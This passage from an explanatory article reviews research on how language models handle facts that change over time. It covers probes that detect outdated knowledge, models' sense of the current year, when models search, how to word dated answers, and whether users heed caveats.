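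Gemma adapted poorly to changes in circumstances. For each question whose class can vary, Piryani and colleagues wrote two short descriptions of the situation that called for different answers. Gemma was right 47 percent of the time with one description and 45 percent with the other, but it got both right for only 14.8 percent of the questions. If its successes had been independent, it would have gotten both right about 21 percent of the time, so it probably often gave the same answer to both.

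A model generated the labels, and nobody checked them against recorded changes. Graduate students agreed with 76 percent of the labels in a sample of 240 questions. The researchers counted a question as one that depends on circumstances if Llama's 13 answers to it varied, but the answers may have varied because the model was uncertain.

### Detecting outdated facts inside a model

Elbadry and colleagues did use recorded changes. They took 3,511 questions from Wikidata about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company. They counted a fact as changed if the answer in April 2026 differed from the answer at the model's training cutoff.

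They then trained a probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict which facts had changed. They tested it on facts that were not in its training data. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could have done well using only the year in the question.

The measure of success is the chance that the probe scores a changed fact higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would get 0.5. The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six models for which confidence-based methods had done no better than chance. Uncertainty is a poor guide because models often give outdated answers with high confidence. In 31 percent of the cases where a model named someone who had left the post before its cutoff, its confidence was higher than for a typical correct answer.

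Elbadry and colleagues also tested the constant-rate formula. They estimated the chance of change as 1 − exp(−ρt), where ρ, the number of past changes per year, equals 1/T. For the 92 percent of questions whose facts had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula scored 0.71 and the probe scored 0.91. The formula beat every confidence-based method without using the model. For the other 8 percent, ρ is zero, so the formula predicts that none of the facts will ever change and can't rank the questions. The probe still scored 0.78 on these.

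A model can't contain news from after its training, so the probe must be detecting something other than that news. Its score depends on the model as well as the question. When the researchers gave identical questions to two models, one trained before a handover and one after, the earlier model got the higher score in at least 97.5 percent of comparisons. They didn't establish which part of training produces the signal, and their other tests suggest that models don't use it when they answer.

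The probe could help a system decide what to look up. In a simulation that allowed lookups for 20 percent of questions, choosing them with the probe caught 63 percent of outdated facts, compared with 49 percent using the constant-rate formula and 45 percent using the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer. The simulation assumed that every lookup returned the right answer. The models had at most 9 billion parameters. Outsiders couldn't use such a probe on most commercial models because it needs access to their internal activations.

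### Whether models know the date and search

A model needs today's date to work out how much time has passed, but it has no clock. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested what year small models assume it is. The researchers asked the models directly and had them continue phrases such as "In 2024 there", where "was" implies that 2024 is over. After training as assistants, the models placed the present within about a year of the end of their training data. This is like setting t close to zero in the survival formula, which leaves almost no reason to doubt an old fact.

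Developers can put the date in the prompt, but the date may not affect everything the model writes. One small model, trained to use such a date, gave the right year for 94.6 percent of 351 target years, but its verb tense matched only 1.7 percent of them. Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5-27B always gave the right year, and its verb tense matched the year 53 percent of the time. Verb tense is an indirect test, so these results don't show how often the models would give outdated facts.

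Models also misjudge when to check something again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an assistant should repeat an earlier lookup after various delays, on topics ranging from published regulations to share prices. Without timestamps, models agreed with people about as often as guessing would. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent on a scale where guessing scores 50. Training models on such examples helped more than giving them instructions.

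Some commercial models decide fairly well when to search. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked models 200 questions about news from November 2025, which they believed was after the models' cutoffs, and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for over 90 percent of the news questions and 1 percent of the others. Mistral Small searched for only 20 percent of the news questions and often declined to answer instead.

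Whether models searched depended partly on how a question was worded. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored models from −1 to 1, with credit for searching and then answering correctly. In the news questions, 58 percent contained a time cue, either a year or a word such as "recent". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on questions with a cue and 0.57 on those without one. Users may well leave out such cues, for example by asking who runs a company without adding "currently".

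A fact that has changed may be harder for a model to get right than a new event, because the model already has an old answer to give. The current version of *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports August 2026 tests of two OpenAI and two Anthropic models on 288 present-tense questions whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs. The models searched for 87.5 to 93.9 percent of the questions, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong. Overall accuracy, including answers given after a search, was only 61 to 71 percent. It rose to between 85 and 91 percent when separate software ran a Google search and gave the models a summary of the top two results.

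### Four ways to word an answer

The table shows four answers to the question of who runs Norvik, an invented company. In this example, it is December 2026, and the model's knowledge of the subject ends in June 2025.

| Wording | Example | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | Ana Ruiz runs Norvik. | The fact can't change, or is very unlikely to have changed yet |
| Dated | Ana Ruiz ran Norvik in June 2025. | The question concerns that date, or nobody can estimate how soon such facts change |
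| Dated, with a chance of change | Ana Ruiz ran Norvik in June 2025. There is about a one-in-three chance that this is out of date or wrong. | The user needs a current answer, a lookup isn't possible, and past changes give a usable rate |
| Looked up | Norvik's website, updated on 1 December 2026, names Tom Berg. | The user will act on the answer and a good source is available |

The bare wording works for the chemical symbol for gold, but for Norvik's chief executive it omits a 35 percent chance of error. The dated wording avoids this but leaves the user to guess how often chief executives change. Adding the chance of change tells the user more, but that figure is only as accurate as the estimate of T. If the date a term ends is public, the model should give that date instead.

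A looked-up answer needs the date of the source as well as the date of the search, because a page fetched today may be two years old. Searching would still help with the question about Norvik's chief executive. In Kale's tests, GPT-5 with search correctly answered 91 percent of questions about fixed past facts and 71 percent of those whose answers had changed. With a 69 percent chance that the chief executive is the same, GPT-5 with search would be right about 85 percent of the time (0.69 × 0.91 + 0.31 × 0.71), compared with 65 percent from memory. The estimate is rough because the two sets of questions differ. A search costs about one cent, so a 20-point gain is worth the money if a wrong answer would cost more than about five cents.

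Searching every time has other drawbacks. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones, such as those with a false premise. Searching also adds delay and has little benefit for facts that never change.

### Whether readers notice the caveat

If every answer includes a warning, readers may learn to ignore it. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a general warning in a randomised trial and found it ineffective. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short texts about finance, health and AI. The warning's position and prominence made no significant difference to how much people thought it had influenced them, and some took it as a sign of honesty. The study is small, and its ratings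 are hard to interpret because people reported a moderate influence even when there was no warning.

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns staff about prescriptions. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes two possible causes of this fatigue. Staff may have too much to process, or they may stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. In a British study cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode them more often than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses who received more alerts may also have been busier, so the number of alerts may not have caused the difference.

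This evidence counts against putting the same caveat on every answer. Signs that a particular answer may be wrong could work better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. But more detail doesn't always help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that showing uncertainty for each word or word fragment made people agree with the model more often. None of these experiments tested a caveat about the age of a fact, so its effect is unknown.

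Adding caveats selectively can make each one more informative. Suppose that 10 of every 100 answers are outdated. If all 100 have a caveat, 90 of the caveats are unnecessary. If a system flags 20 answers and catches 63 percent of the outdated ones, as the probe did in simulation, about six of the 20 caveats are justified, and about four outdated answers still have no caveat. The system could also look up the 20 flagged answers first and add a caveat only where it found no reliable source.
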